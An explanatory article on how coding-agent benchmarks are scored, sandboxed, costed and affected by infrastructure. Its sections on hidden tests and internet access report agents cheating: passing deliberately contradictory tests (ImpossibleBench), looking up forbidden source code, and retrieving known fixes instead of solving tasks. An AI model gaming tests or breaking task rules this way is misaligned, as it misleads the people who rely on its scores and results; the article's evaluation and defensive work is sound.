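The all-pass rate doesn't distinguish GPT-5 mini from Claude Opus 4.7, although one passed three times as many tests as the other. The other two scores rank the Opus models differently, but the gaps are only one task on the threshold score and 0.8 points on the test pass rate, so there may be no real difference between the models.

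### Not all failures matter equally

The best copies of gotree in MirrorCode failed only one of 2,001 tests, and it was a minor one. A to-do list that loses every task on reload might also fail only one test, if only one of the suite's 50 tests reloads the page. All of these programs fail under the all-pass rate, and all have a test pass rate of 98% or higher.

A high test pass rate can also come from many easy checks. If ten tests read different lines of the same help text, a program that prints the text correctly gets credit ten times. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks in the style of ProgramBench, tries to keep programs from earning most of their score by reproducing "a shallow interface". Up to 15 runs by five models write tests for each program. This would produce a lot of repetition, so a later step removes tests that duplicate another test or check only part of what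 another test checks. Removing exact duplicates can change the test pass rate but not the all-pass rate, because a program that passes one copy of a test passes them all.

Another remedy is to weight tests by importance. The score for a task is then the total weight of the passed tests divided by the total weight of all tests. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests a weight of 100 for a really important test and 1 for a rarely used, poorly documented feature. If a suite has 10 tests with weight 100 and 760 with weight 1, a program that fails only the 10 important tests scores 98.7% without weights and 43% with them.

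But somebody has to choose the weights, and a different choice could change how the models rank. FrontierCode's blockers are a cruder form of weighting that needs fewer decisions, since a maintainer only has to say which requirements are essential.

The one clear use of partial credit is in training. Vetto points out that many small checks give a model a detailed reward. If only a perfect program earned a reward, almost every early attempt at a ProgramBench task would score zero, and training would have almost nothing to reinforce.

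### Passing 770 tests at once

The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests. If a program gets each tested behaviour right with probability *p*, and the results are independent, it passes all of them with probability *p*<sup>770</sup>:

| Behaviours right | Chance of passing all 770 tests |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 46% |
| 99.99% | 93% |

A program that is right 99% of the time would get a perfect result about once in 2,300 tries.

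It is unrealistic to assume that tests fail independently, because one fault usually breaks several tests. besthub.dev's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* describes a version of cmatrix, the falling-characters program, that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at its "ultra-high" reasoning setting. It failed 19 tests because of two bugs, one of which was that it treated colour names as case-sensitive.

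Clustering like this makes a perfect result much more likely for the same test pass rate. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 groups of ten, and a fault always breaks a whole group. If the program gets each group right 99% of the time, its average test pass rate is still 99%, but it passes everything 46% of the time, instead of 0.04% if the tests failed independently. The test pass rate counts a fault once for every test it breaks, so two small bugs in how the program handles colour names can lower the rate more than a serious bug that only one test covers.

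Results on finished web products look roughly as this arithmetic predicts. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark that the company Replit uses to choose models for its app-building platform. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. When a product is finished, a testing agent works through an average of 32 test plans, and the build passes only if every plan does. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. If each build had 32 independent plans, each with a 98% chance of passing, about 52% of builds would pass. The actual rate could be higher because failures cluster in the same builds, because of rounding, or because the number of plans varies between products.

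Strict scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a testing agent wrongly failed 1% of working plans, a perfect product would pass all 32 plans only 72% of the time. Catasta reports that the grading protocol was validated for this reason.

### Does strict scoring make progress look sudden?

ProgramBench's all-pass rate was zero for all nine models at launch. About a week later, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task, cmatrix, which raised the rate to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 solved it at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. According to besthub.dev, it also passed at least 95% of the tests on 26 tasks, or 13% of the benchmark, compared with 3% for the previous leader. Some of that gain may come from the higher reasoning settings, because the launch results used each company's default settings.

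Much stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. In an interview that Snorkel AI published in June 2026, John Yang guessed that a model would solve 80% of the tasks in a year to a year and a half.

A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that any benchmark can be made to show a sudden jump by grouping its questions into batches and failing a whole batch for one wrong answer. The score then stays near zero for a long time before rising sharply. The commenter would rather see the full distribution of test results.

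The arithmetic supports the objection. With 770 independent tests, a program's chance of passing all of them rises from 10% to 90% as its share of correct behaviours rises from 99.70% to 99.99%. Lowering the threshold moves this jump but doesn't remove it. At a 95% threshold, a program that gets 94% of behaviours right passes about 12% of the time, and one that gets 96% right passes about 92% of the time.

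The rise is more gradual over a whole benchmark because easy tasks reach the jump earlier than hard ones. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 73.8% of the tests on ProgramBench's easy tasks and 25.0% on the hard ones. The rise is also more gradual when failures are clustered.

Yang and colleagues kept the all-pass rate as their main score because "even a single failed test can imply a fundamental flaw." They treat the test pass rate as useful only for comparing models, and warn that it doesn't reliably track how much of a program works. They also publish the distribution the commenter asked for. About 18% of runs passed 5% of the tests or fewer, the median run passed 32%, and fewer than 5% of runs passed more than 90%.

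A sudden rise in the strict score can be real progress for the user, even when the share of plans passed rises much less. In ViBench 2.0, three successive releases of one model family raised the strict score on the public products from 3% to 53%. If the plans were independent, that would correspond to a rise from about 90% to 98% in the share of plans passed. A customer who needs a working product would notice the change in the strict score. The share of plans passed is more useful for forecasting the next release, since it would have been rising while the strict score was still close to zero.

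Another proposal in the same discussion replaces the fixed suite with a second model, which would read both programs' code and look for an input on which they differ. The candidate would pass if the model found none. This would avoid giving credit for repeated checks, but scores would depend on how good the second model was and would fall whenever a better one replaced it.

### Programs that don't build and runs that don't count

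A program that doesn't build passes no tests, so it should score zero and its task should stay in the denominator. Suppose a model passes 60% of the tests on 160 tasks and submits programs that don't build for another 40. Its test pass rate over all 200 tasks is 48%. If the benchmark drops the 40 failed builds, the rate rises to 60%, which is higher than if the model had submitted poor but working programs for those tasks.

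If the sandbox runs out of disk space or the harness crashes, the result is not a valid measurement of the program, and the test should be run again. An invalid measurement can look like a real failure, so it helps to run the reference program in the same environment. If that fails too, the fault is probably in the environment. Whoever runs the benchmark should decide these rules before seeing the scores, because it is tempting to find a technical excuse for a disappointing zero.

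A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%, apparently on a single task, and concluded that something had to be broken. Such a gap is worth checking, but one early mistake in the better model's program, such as misreading every command-line option, could also cause it.

Time limits are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 reached ProgramBench's six-hour limit on 29 of 200 tasks. The agent gets a warning when ten minutes remain, so managing time is part of the task and running out is a fair failure. But if the model provider's servers were slow, the timeout is also partly a failed measurement.

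Denominators can also shrink by accident. No whole number of tasks out of 200 gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's threshold score of 1.6%, but 3 out of 188 does. Yang and colleagues report 1,800 total runs in some places and 1,788 in others, so 12 of this model's runs may be missing. With the denominator fixed at 200, the score would be 1.5% unless a missing run had succeeded. The difference is small here, but it would matter for a model that lost 50 runs.

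Benchmarks also differ in how they score cheating. ProgramBench counts a program as unsolved if the agent cheated. Senior SWE-Bench, which grades changes to existing software, treats the attempt as invalid. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, explains that its leaderboard leaves out tasks on which a top model cheated. The first version left out 12 of its 100 tasks. The current one leaves out only 5, because each model gets three attempts and usually has one without cheating that can be scored. All models' scores have the same denominator, which makes the comparison fair, but a new model that cheats on other tasks could change every model's score.

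### How much a lead means

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work that people might ask for, and a different sample would give a different score. For an all-pass rate *p* on *N* tasks, the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

On ScratchWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 65 of 83 tasks (78%) with high-level commands. The standard error is 4.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 69% to 87%.

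Suppose another agent solves 60 of these tasks, which puts it six points behind. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, only those that one solved and the other missed help show which agent is better. If the leader solved ten tasks that the other missed, and the other solved five that the leader missed, two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. If the leader solved all 60 of the other's tasks plus five more, the figure would still be 6%. A lead of five tasks out of 83 is therefore weak evidence that the leader is better.

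Smaller samples give less precise scores. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a 38% success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a small set of software tasks, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

More tests per task make the verdict on each program more reliable but don't solve this problem, because they don't make the choice of programs more representative. ProgramBench has almost 250,000 tests but only 200 programs, so its standard error would be 3.5 percentage points if the all-pass rate were 50%.

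### More than one attempt

An agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because models choose their words and actions partly at random. The machines add further variation. Benchmarks therefore sometimes run each task several times and report two more scores. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a task has had *n* attempts and *c* of them succeeded, the estimates are

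pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark then averages over tasks.

Pass@3 and pass^3 can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on all three measures. A model with an even chance of solving each task also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%. The high pass@3 is only useful to someone who can tell which of the three programs works, and a user without the hidden tests often can't. Pass^3 is more relevant when nobody will check the result.

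Models with the same score can differ in which tasks they solve and how reliably they solve them. On Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 of the 95 remaining tasks to the required standard of behaviour and code quality, for a pass@1 of 34.7%. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 were solved by at least one. Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass@3 and pass^3, so it solved the widest range of tasks and was the most reliable across repeated attempts.

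Ehrenberg writes that these three models "stand alone", more than four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. That lead amounts to four tasks, and the standard error of each score is almost five points. Repeating the attempts reduces the effect of chance on each result, but the sample still has only 95 tasks.

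## Isolating the program, the tests and the answers

A score means little if the agent copied its program or if the program could influence its own grade. Harnesses guard against both by running agents and the programs they write in sandboxes, which limit what software can access.

Isolation protects the host, the computer that runs the harness, from unchecked code. A faulty candidate might delete the wrong folder or fill the disk, and a harness that grades thousands of programs will eventually run one that does. Isolation also protects the verdict from the agent that built the program. An agent that can read or change the hidden tests, or find a finished solution, can pass without writing a working program.

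Sandboxing the agent in a virtual machine protects the host, but if the hidden tests are in the same machine, the agent may be able to read or change them, so the verdict can't be trusted.

### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they separate a program from the host's kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. Programs use the kernel through system calls, for example to open a file.

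A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine. Docker, a common tool for running containers, uses the Linux kernel's namespaces to limit what the programs can see and its control groups to limit how much memory and processor time they can use. All the containers on a machine still share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape its container. According to the documentation of gVisor, a stricter kind of sandbox, a program isolated only in this way is "only one system call away from host compromise".

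gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It intercepts the program's system calls and handles them with its own version of Linux, written from scratch. If a program asks for its process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own list, and the request never reaches the host. An attacker would have to break both kernels to escape, and they share no code. The drawback is that a program can't use any Linux feature that gVisor lacks, so a correct candidate might fail in this sandbox and work everywhere else.

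A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own complete kernel, and the processor enforces the boundary around it. gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines "the gold standard" of isolation but notes that they use more resources. Firecracker, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses fewer by leaving out almost everything a server program doesn't need. Its small virtual machines have a network connection, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. According to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, they start in under 125 milliseconds and add less than 5 MiB of memory each. They have no graphics hardware and run only fairly recent Linux kernels.

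A full desktop virtual machine also imitates a screen, a mouse and other devices, so it can run Windows and ordinary desktop applications.

| Sandbox | What separates it from the host | Start time | Programs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Features of the shared kernel | About 0.1 seconds | Command-line tools and web applications, if the risk of an attack is low |
| Container with gVisor | A second kernel written in software | About 0.5 seconds | Untrusted Linux programs that use common kernel features |
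| Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel | Under 0.125 seconds | Untrusted Linux tools and servers, including ones gVisor can't run |
| Full desktop virtual machine | A complete imitation computer | Seconds or more | Windows programs and others that need a full desktop |

The start times come from different machines and are only a rough guide. Both container figures come from one personal blog post, *a tour of the gvisor front*, in which gVisor containers took about four times as long to start as plain ones. The figure for full virtual machines comes from *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, but a Windows desktop may need much longer before an application is ready to test. For a test suite that runs for minutes, the differences between the first three start times hardly matter.

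The choice therefore depends mostly on the program. A headless browser can draw an ordinary web page without a graphics card, so the to-do list can run in any of the four. A Windows program like Logbert needs a Windows machine. gVisor also slows some programs during the test. Its *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure calculation but a large one for programs that mostly make small system calls, so a correct database server could miss a tight time limit.

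None of these sandboxes protects what is inside it. gVisor's documentation notes that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program can still reach everything the sandbox can reach, and it recommends a separate sandbox for each customer. For the same reason, a harness should give each candidate its own sandbox and keep the tests out of the agent's sandbox.

### A clean grading run

For the to-do list, a sound grading run could go like this:

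1. The harness starts a build environment from a fixed image, a saved disk with an operating system and programming tools. It adds the request but not the hidden tests.
2. When the agent finishes, the harness copies out only the submission, meaning the source files and build instructions. It leaves behind running programs, temporary files and anything the agent installed by hand.
3. The harness shuts down the first environment, starts a second one from a clean image and builds the to-do list there.
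4. It adds the hidden tests, replacing any files of the same name in the submission.
5. It starts the to-do list, runs the tests and stores the results outside the sandbox.
6. It deletes the second environment.

The tests are added after the build because the agent wrote the build instructions, which can run any command and could read tests that were already there. Even so, the program then runs in the same sandbox as the tests. It is safer to put the to-do list app in one sandbox and the browser script and expected results in another, so that only ordinary web traffic passes between them. Similarly, a harness can send input to a command-line tool and compare the output outside the tool's sandbox.

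CUA-SWE, the benchmark of software repairs, follows most of these steps. Wang and colleagues keep the tests and reference repairs outside the agent's workspace. After the agent stops, the evaluator applies its changes to a clean copy of the project, rebuilds the application and runs the hidden tests. The evaluator also checks that the evaluation files are intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

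A correct repair still counts as a failure if the agent used an interface that its test condition forbids. The comparison between agents with and without access to the running application depends on this rule. On tasks about running online services, GPT-6-Astra solved 80% with access and none without it. If agents without access could have queried the service in some other way, the comparison would have shown little about the value of using the screen.

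When Yang and colleagues first built ProgramBench, they compiled each reference program in the container that the agent would later use, then had a model write a script to delete the source code. The scripts often missed hidden files and build leftovers, which agents then found. The researchers switched to compiling in a separate container and copying only the finished program across. This is more reliable because nobody has to think of every file that might leak information. Before grading, they also delete any copy of the reference program from the submission, so that the submitted program can't pass its input to the original.

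Resetting a Windows machine is slower if the harness has to reinstall everything. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 28 tasks in which agents operate existing Windows software such as a program for dental practices, avoids this with disposable overlays. Every run gets a fresh virtual machine based on a fixed disk image. The machine writes all changes to a temporary layer on top of the image, and the harness discards that layer after checking the result. The benchmark grades how agents use software, but a harness for testing Windows programs that agents have built could use the same set-up. QEMU, a program for running virtual machines, has a similar snapshot mode, which treats the disk image as read-only and writes changes to a temporary file.

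In one run, an agent added a patient to the dental system but saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Without the overlay, the wrong record would still have been there when the next agent started.

### When agents can see the tests

Keeping tests out of the build environment matters because agents sometimes pass visible tests without doing the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. In one example, the task is to count certain whole numbers in a range. The right count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told agents to put the written task first, so a program can pass only by departing from that task, and the pass rate is the cheating rate.

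GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. The 76% figure may overstate deliberate cheating, because SWE-bench descriptions are often incomplete and an agent could take an altered test as a clarification of what the user wants. Passing a second version of the tasks is harder to excuse, because it contains two tests that require contradictory results from the same code. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those from SWE-bench. The models in the study date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

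Zhong and colleagues then tried several remedies. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, though partly because an agent that can't see a wrong expected result is unlikely to produce it by accident. It also lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and prevented some of the cheating.

Instructions helped much more on short problems than on large ones. On the short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, strict wording only lowered it from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 stop and report a faulty task to a human worked better there, cutting the rate from 54% to 9%, although the same option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

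Checking the records afterwards is a weaker safeguard. Models that reviewed the agents' work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

Hidden tests also catch programs that work only in the cases the agent could see, even when the agent didn't try to cheat. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) summarizes SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks, from small data parsers to operating system kernels. Every leading model passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden tests that imitated real use. The causes included subtle bugs as well as deliberate shortcuts, so a failed hidden test is not in itself evidence of cheating.

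### Answers on the internet

Hiding the tests doesn't help if the agent can download a finished solution. The programs in ProgramBench are open source, so anyone can read their code online.

Yang and colleagues first gave agents internet access but forbade them to look up the source code. Nine model judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then read the record of every attempt. The researchers flagged a task if at least five judges found a violation. They flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the three stronger models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the violations.

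The nine judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these three models' tasks, but a single dissenting vote appears to count as a disagreement. If each judge independently made mistakes on only 5% of tasks, the nine would still be split on 37% of them.

Some of the splits reflected a problem with the rule, though. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of other developers' libraries stored on its machine. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. On another task, the agent read the original program's public documentation online, which four judges called cheating and five didn't. One changed vote would have reversed either verdict, but adding more judges wouldn't settle what the rule should forbid.

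The researchers decided to block internet access entirely, which takes one setting in Docker. According to Docker's *None network driver*, a container with its network set to "none" has only a loopback device, an internal connection that lets programs in the container communicate with each other. A to-do list's server and the browser that tests it can therefore still work together if both are inside the container.

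Many projects need to download libraries during the build, so blocking all network access isn't always practical. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used a harness that blocks all connections except those to software package registries (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The harness also removes the project's version history while the agent works, because that history can contain the fix.

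The ordinary harness allowed both. Cursor had a model audit 731 SWE-Bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, without showing it which attempts had passed. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In the stricter harness, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

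Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently solve most of the tasks in that 63% without help, but it often looked up the answer anyway. If it had been unable to solve any of them alone, its score in the stricter harness would have been only about 32%.

The fall in the scores is stronger evidence than the auditor's count, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement of what counts as retrieval. But part of the fall may come from SWE-Bench Pro's overly strict tests, which pass a copied fix but may fail an agent's own correct one. The stricter harness also stops agents from reading documentation online. This probably had little effect, at least on Claude Opus 4.6, whose score fell by less than a point.

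Jain reports results on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, for 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. These are three of them:

| Model | Ordinary harness | Stricter harness | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest setting | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st, unchanged |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th to 18th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest setting | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th to 8th |

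Claude Opus 4.8's apparent lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 15 points to 6. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons and promotes its own benchmark, made from private code, as an alternative. But the results don't favor Cursor's own model, which had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

The size of these effects depends on the set-up. Agents tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used older copies of the tasks, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later changes from the version histories.

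### What isolation costs in realism

Professional programmers can usually read a project's tests, search the web and install libraries. If an agent can't do these things, its score may underestimate what it could do in a real job. MirrorCode's mix of visible and hidden tests is one compromise.

Rebuilding a program in a fresh environment is a fair test when other people will install it. The test is less relevant when someone asks an agent to repair a program on a laptop and will only use it there.

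Internet access is harder to restrict fairly. Jain argues that it can be a legitimate part of a task, since some benchmarks are meant to test how well agents use the information around a project. It becomes a problem when the public web contains the answer. Benchmarks made from private code can leave the internet open, but outsiders can't audit them. Whoever runs a benchmark should at least publish its network policy, because scores measure different abilities depending on whether agents had internet access.

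Running offline also doesn't stop a model from reproducing source code it memorized in training. Yang and colleagues tried to make this harder by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original program's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored noticeably lower, which is consistent with their having relied on memory. But the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed. The rule also pushed agents towards Python, whose share of the submissions rose from 36% to 51%. Some of the score changes may therefore reflect how well each model writes Python, so the experiment can't show how much any model remembered.

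## Time, money and noise in sandboxed runs

Isolation adds work to every run because the harness has to prepare one clean environment for the agent and another for grading. But the model that writes the program usually accounts for most of the cost of a long building task. The machines' memory, speed and network connection can also change the score.

### A formula for one full run

A full run puts one model through every task in a benchmark. Its cost is roughly

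*C* = *N* × *k* × (*F* + *w* × (*b* + *g*) + *J*) + *S* + (*E* + *U*) / *R*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N*, *k* | Number of tasks, and attempts per task |
| *F* | Model fees for the building agent, per attempt |
| *w* | Price of a machine per hour |
| *b*, *g* | Machine hours for building and for testing, per attempt |
| *J* | Fees for a testing agent, per attempt (zero for scripted tests) |
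| *S* | Storing and moving the images |
| *E*, *U* | Preparing the environments and tests, and keeping them working |
| *R* | Number of full runs that share *E* and *U* |

ProgramBench supplies some of these figures. Yang and colleagues gave each agent 20 processors and 60 GB of memory for up to six hours. Claude Opus 4.7's fees averaged $3.81 per task. They capped model fees for preparation at $9 per task, or $1,800 for the whole benchmark, a cost that can be spread across the nine models in the study. The Centre for Software Excellence puts a typical image for this kind of benchmark at 1.4 GB. The other figures are assumptions: such a machine costs $1 an hour, the agent takes two hours, each test takes a second, and storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month.

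| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 200 × $3.81 | $762 |
| Machine while the agent builds | 200 × 2 hours × $1 | $400 |
| Machine for 248,853 tests | 69 hours × $1 | $69 |
| Image storage | 200 × 1.4 GB × $0.10 | $28 |
| Share of preparation | $1,800 / 9 | $200 |
| Total | | $1,459 |

Running the tests accounts for less than 5% of the total cost. Model fees vary far more than any other cost, from $0.03 per task for GPT-5 mini to $27.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the other costs stayed the same, a full run would cost $703 with GPT-5 mini and $6,115 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 mini made only about 15 calls per task, so it probably finished much sooner. But even at 15 minutes per task, the machines for a full run would cost $50, compared with $6 for the model.

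Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better program. Across the ProgramBench runs, the correlation between a run's cost and its test pass rate was only 0.21. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12.4% after using 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at a cost of $9,600, while GPT-6 Luna scored 16.4% for about $100.

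Applications with graphical interfaces cost more per task. *RecreationWorld* allows 20 hours per attempt on a pool of virtual machines, so a full run of its 250 tasks could take up to 5,000 machine-hours. On 39 Windows tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4.12 hours and an estimated $90.50 in model fees per task. At $1 an hour, the machine would add about $4.

Much of that fee pays for the agent to reread earlier screens. After every click, it receives a new description of the screen, which stays in the record it reads before each later step. Input averaged 23 to 259 million tokens per attempt, depending on the model and platform. When the researchers let the agent write short scripts that performed several actions and returned only the results it asked for, the fee fell to $41.58 and the time to 3.04 hours, with similar scores. The comparison used one attempt per task in each set-up, so the exact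 saving is uncertain, but it is far more than a cheaper virtual machine could save.

Using an agent to test programs adds fees to each attempt. In WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues allow up to 100 exploration steps per application and then use 14 model calls to score its appearance and usability. If each step or call cost 2 cents, grading all 369 applications from one model would cost up to $841. That estimate excludes the cost of the model that suggests where to explore and the agent that checks the requirements.

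### Preparing and storing the environments

Each task needs an environment with the right version of every library. Finding those versions by hand is slow, so benchmark makers increasingly give the job to agents. In ProgramBench, an agent read each project's installation notes and automated build files, installed whatever was missing and recorded the commands that worked. This usually cost more than any other part of the preparation, including writing the tests.

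Recording the commands doesn't guarantee that they will work later. SWE-bench originally gave users build instructions instead of finished images, and most of the instructions didn't fix library versions. Epoch AI points out that the same instructions can therefore produce a different environment a year later, or fail because a library has moved. Some of the tasks date from 2015. Epoch AI couldn't build 4 of the 2,294 images.

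Saving the finished images avoids this but takes a lot of storage. The Centre for Software Excellence estimates that 7,304 tasks with one image each would need more than 10 TB. At the same size per image, the 800,000 training tasks that Qwen Team assembled would need over 1,000 TB.

Sharing image layers saves disk space. Docker stores an image as a stack of layers, each holding the file changes made by one build instruction, and images with the same lower layers can share one stored copy of them. SWE-bench has 850 tasks from the web framework Django, and in a typical one the top layer took up 330 MB. Nearly all of that was a fresh download of Django with its full version history. Epoch AI moved the download to a lower layer that many Django tasks share, which cut the top layer to 40 MB. If all 850 tasks had top layers of these sizes, the total for those layers would fall from about 280 GB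 to 34 GB.

With similar changes elsewhere, the full set of SWE-bench images shrank from 684 GiB to 67 GiB, and the SWE-bench Verified images shrank from 189 GiB to 30 GiB. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) reports reducing the SWE-bench Verified images to 5 GiB by also removing unneeded files and compressing the rest. The first set-up on a new machine had taken 30 hours because of limits on download speed, but the 5 GiB set downloads in under a minute.

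Epoch AI could then run SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 processors and 128 GB of memory. Each run used 100 to 150 million tokens, or around 2 million a minute, which requires high rate limits from the model's provider. The models were older and used at most 300,000 tokens per task. A faster download makes little difference to the total time when an agent works for four hours.

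Environments that don't work can also remove tasks from the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

### Upkeep

A task that needs the internet can change even if its image is fixed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed images, but agents could download things while they worked, and in nine of the 89 tasks something outside the image had changed since release. Another eight tasks had too little memory, processor power or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. These were among the 28 tasks the maintainers repaired in May 2026. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from the repairs, 12.1%.

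*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. The ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958), so the faults had affected the scores more than the order. The faults also wasted money, since 28.8% of the tokens that agents had spent on failed attempts at the changed tasks went on work that the repaired version accepts as solvable.

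Repairs can cost more than a run. If each of the 28 repairs took an engineer four hours at $100 an hour, the total would be $11,200, more than the fees for Claude Sonnet 5's run on version 4.0.

A repair may also mean that old results can't be compared with new ones. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used version numbers that show how much work users have to repeat. A change to the agent's environment or instructions requires a new run. A change to the tests requires only regrading, and a change to the documentation requires neither. In the ProgramBench example, regrading stored programs would cost about $69 instead of $1,459, which is a good reason to keep every submission.

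### Memory limits that change the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much the machine running an eval affects the scores. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

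The cause was how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor power. A container has two settings, the resources the system reserves for it and the limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. These are three of the settings:

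| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes would explain less than half of that gain even if every one had become a success. Anthropic's explanation for the rest is that agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries.

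One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of data science libraries, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which AI model looks better. Calling this effect noise is slightly misleading, because tight and loose limits test different skills.

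The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads below three points unless the set-ups are known to match. That is a sensible rule, but the right threshold depends on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores under the most and least generous machine settings differed by six points, so even a five-point lead could come from the settings. For memory effects on SWE-bench, three points is probably stricter than necessary.

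Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose time, processor and memory limits that don't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit. The leading models rarely reach it, but a stuck agent can occupy a machine for the full eight hours.

### Busy processors, networks and clocks

A harness can save money by running many sandboxes on one machine, but they then compete for its processors. ProgramBench stops any single action by the agent after three minutes. A build that takes two minutes on a quiet machine could take four on a busy one and exceed the limit. An agent can avoid this by running the build in the background, though it may not do so. The six-hour limit on the whole run mattered less, since only 1.9% of runs reached it.

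Resource limits can also affect grading. CoreWeave, a cloud company, gives each SWE-bench grading sandbox 2 processors and 4 GiB of memory by default. That is cheap and may be enough for a small patch. But if an agent built and tested a program with 20 processors and 60 GB of memory, the program could run out of memory in this sandbox, and the harness would record a failure.

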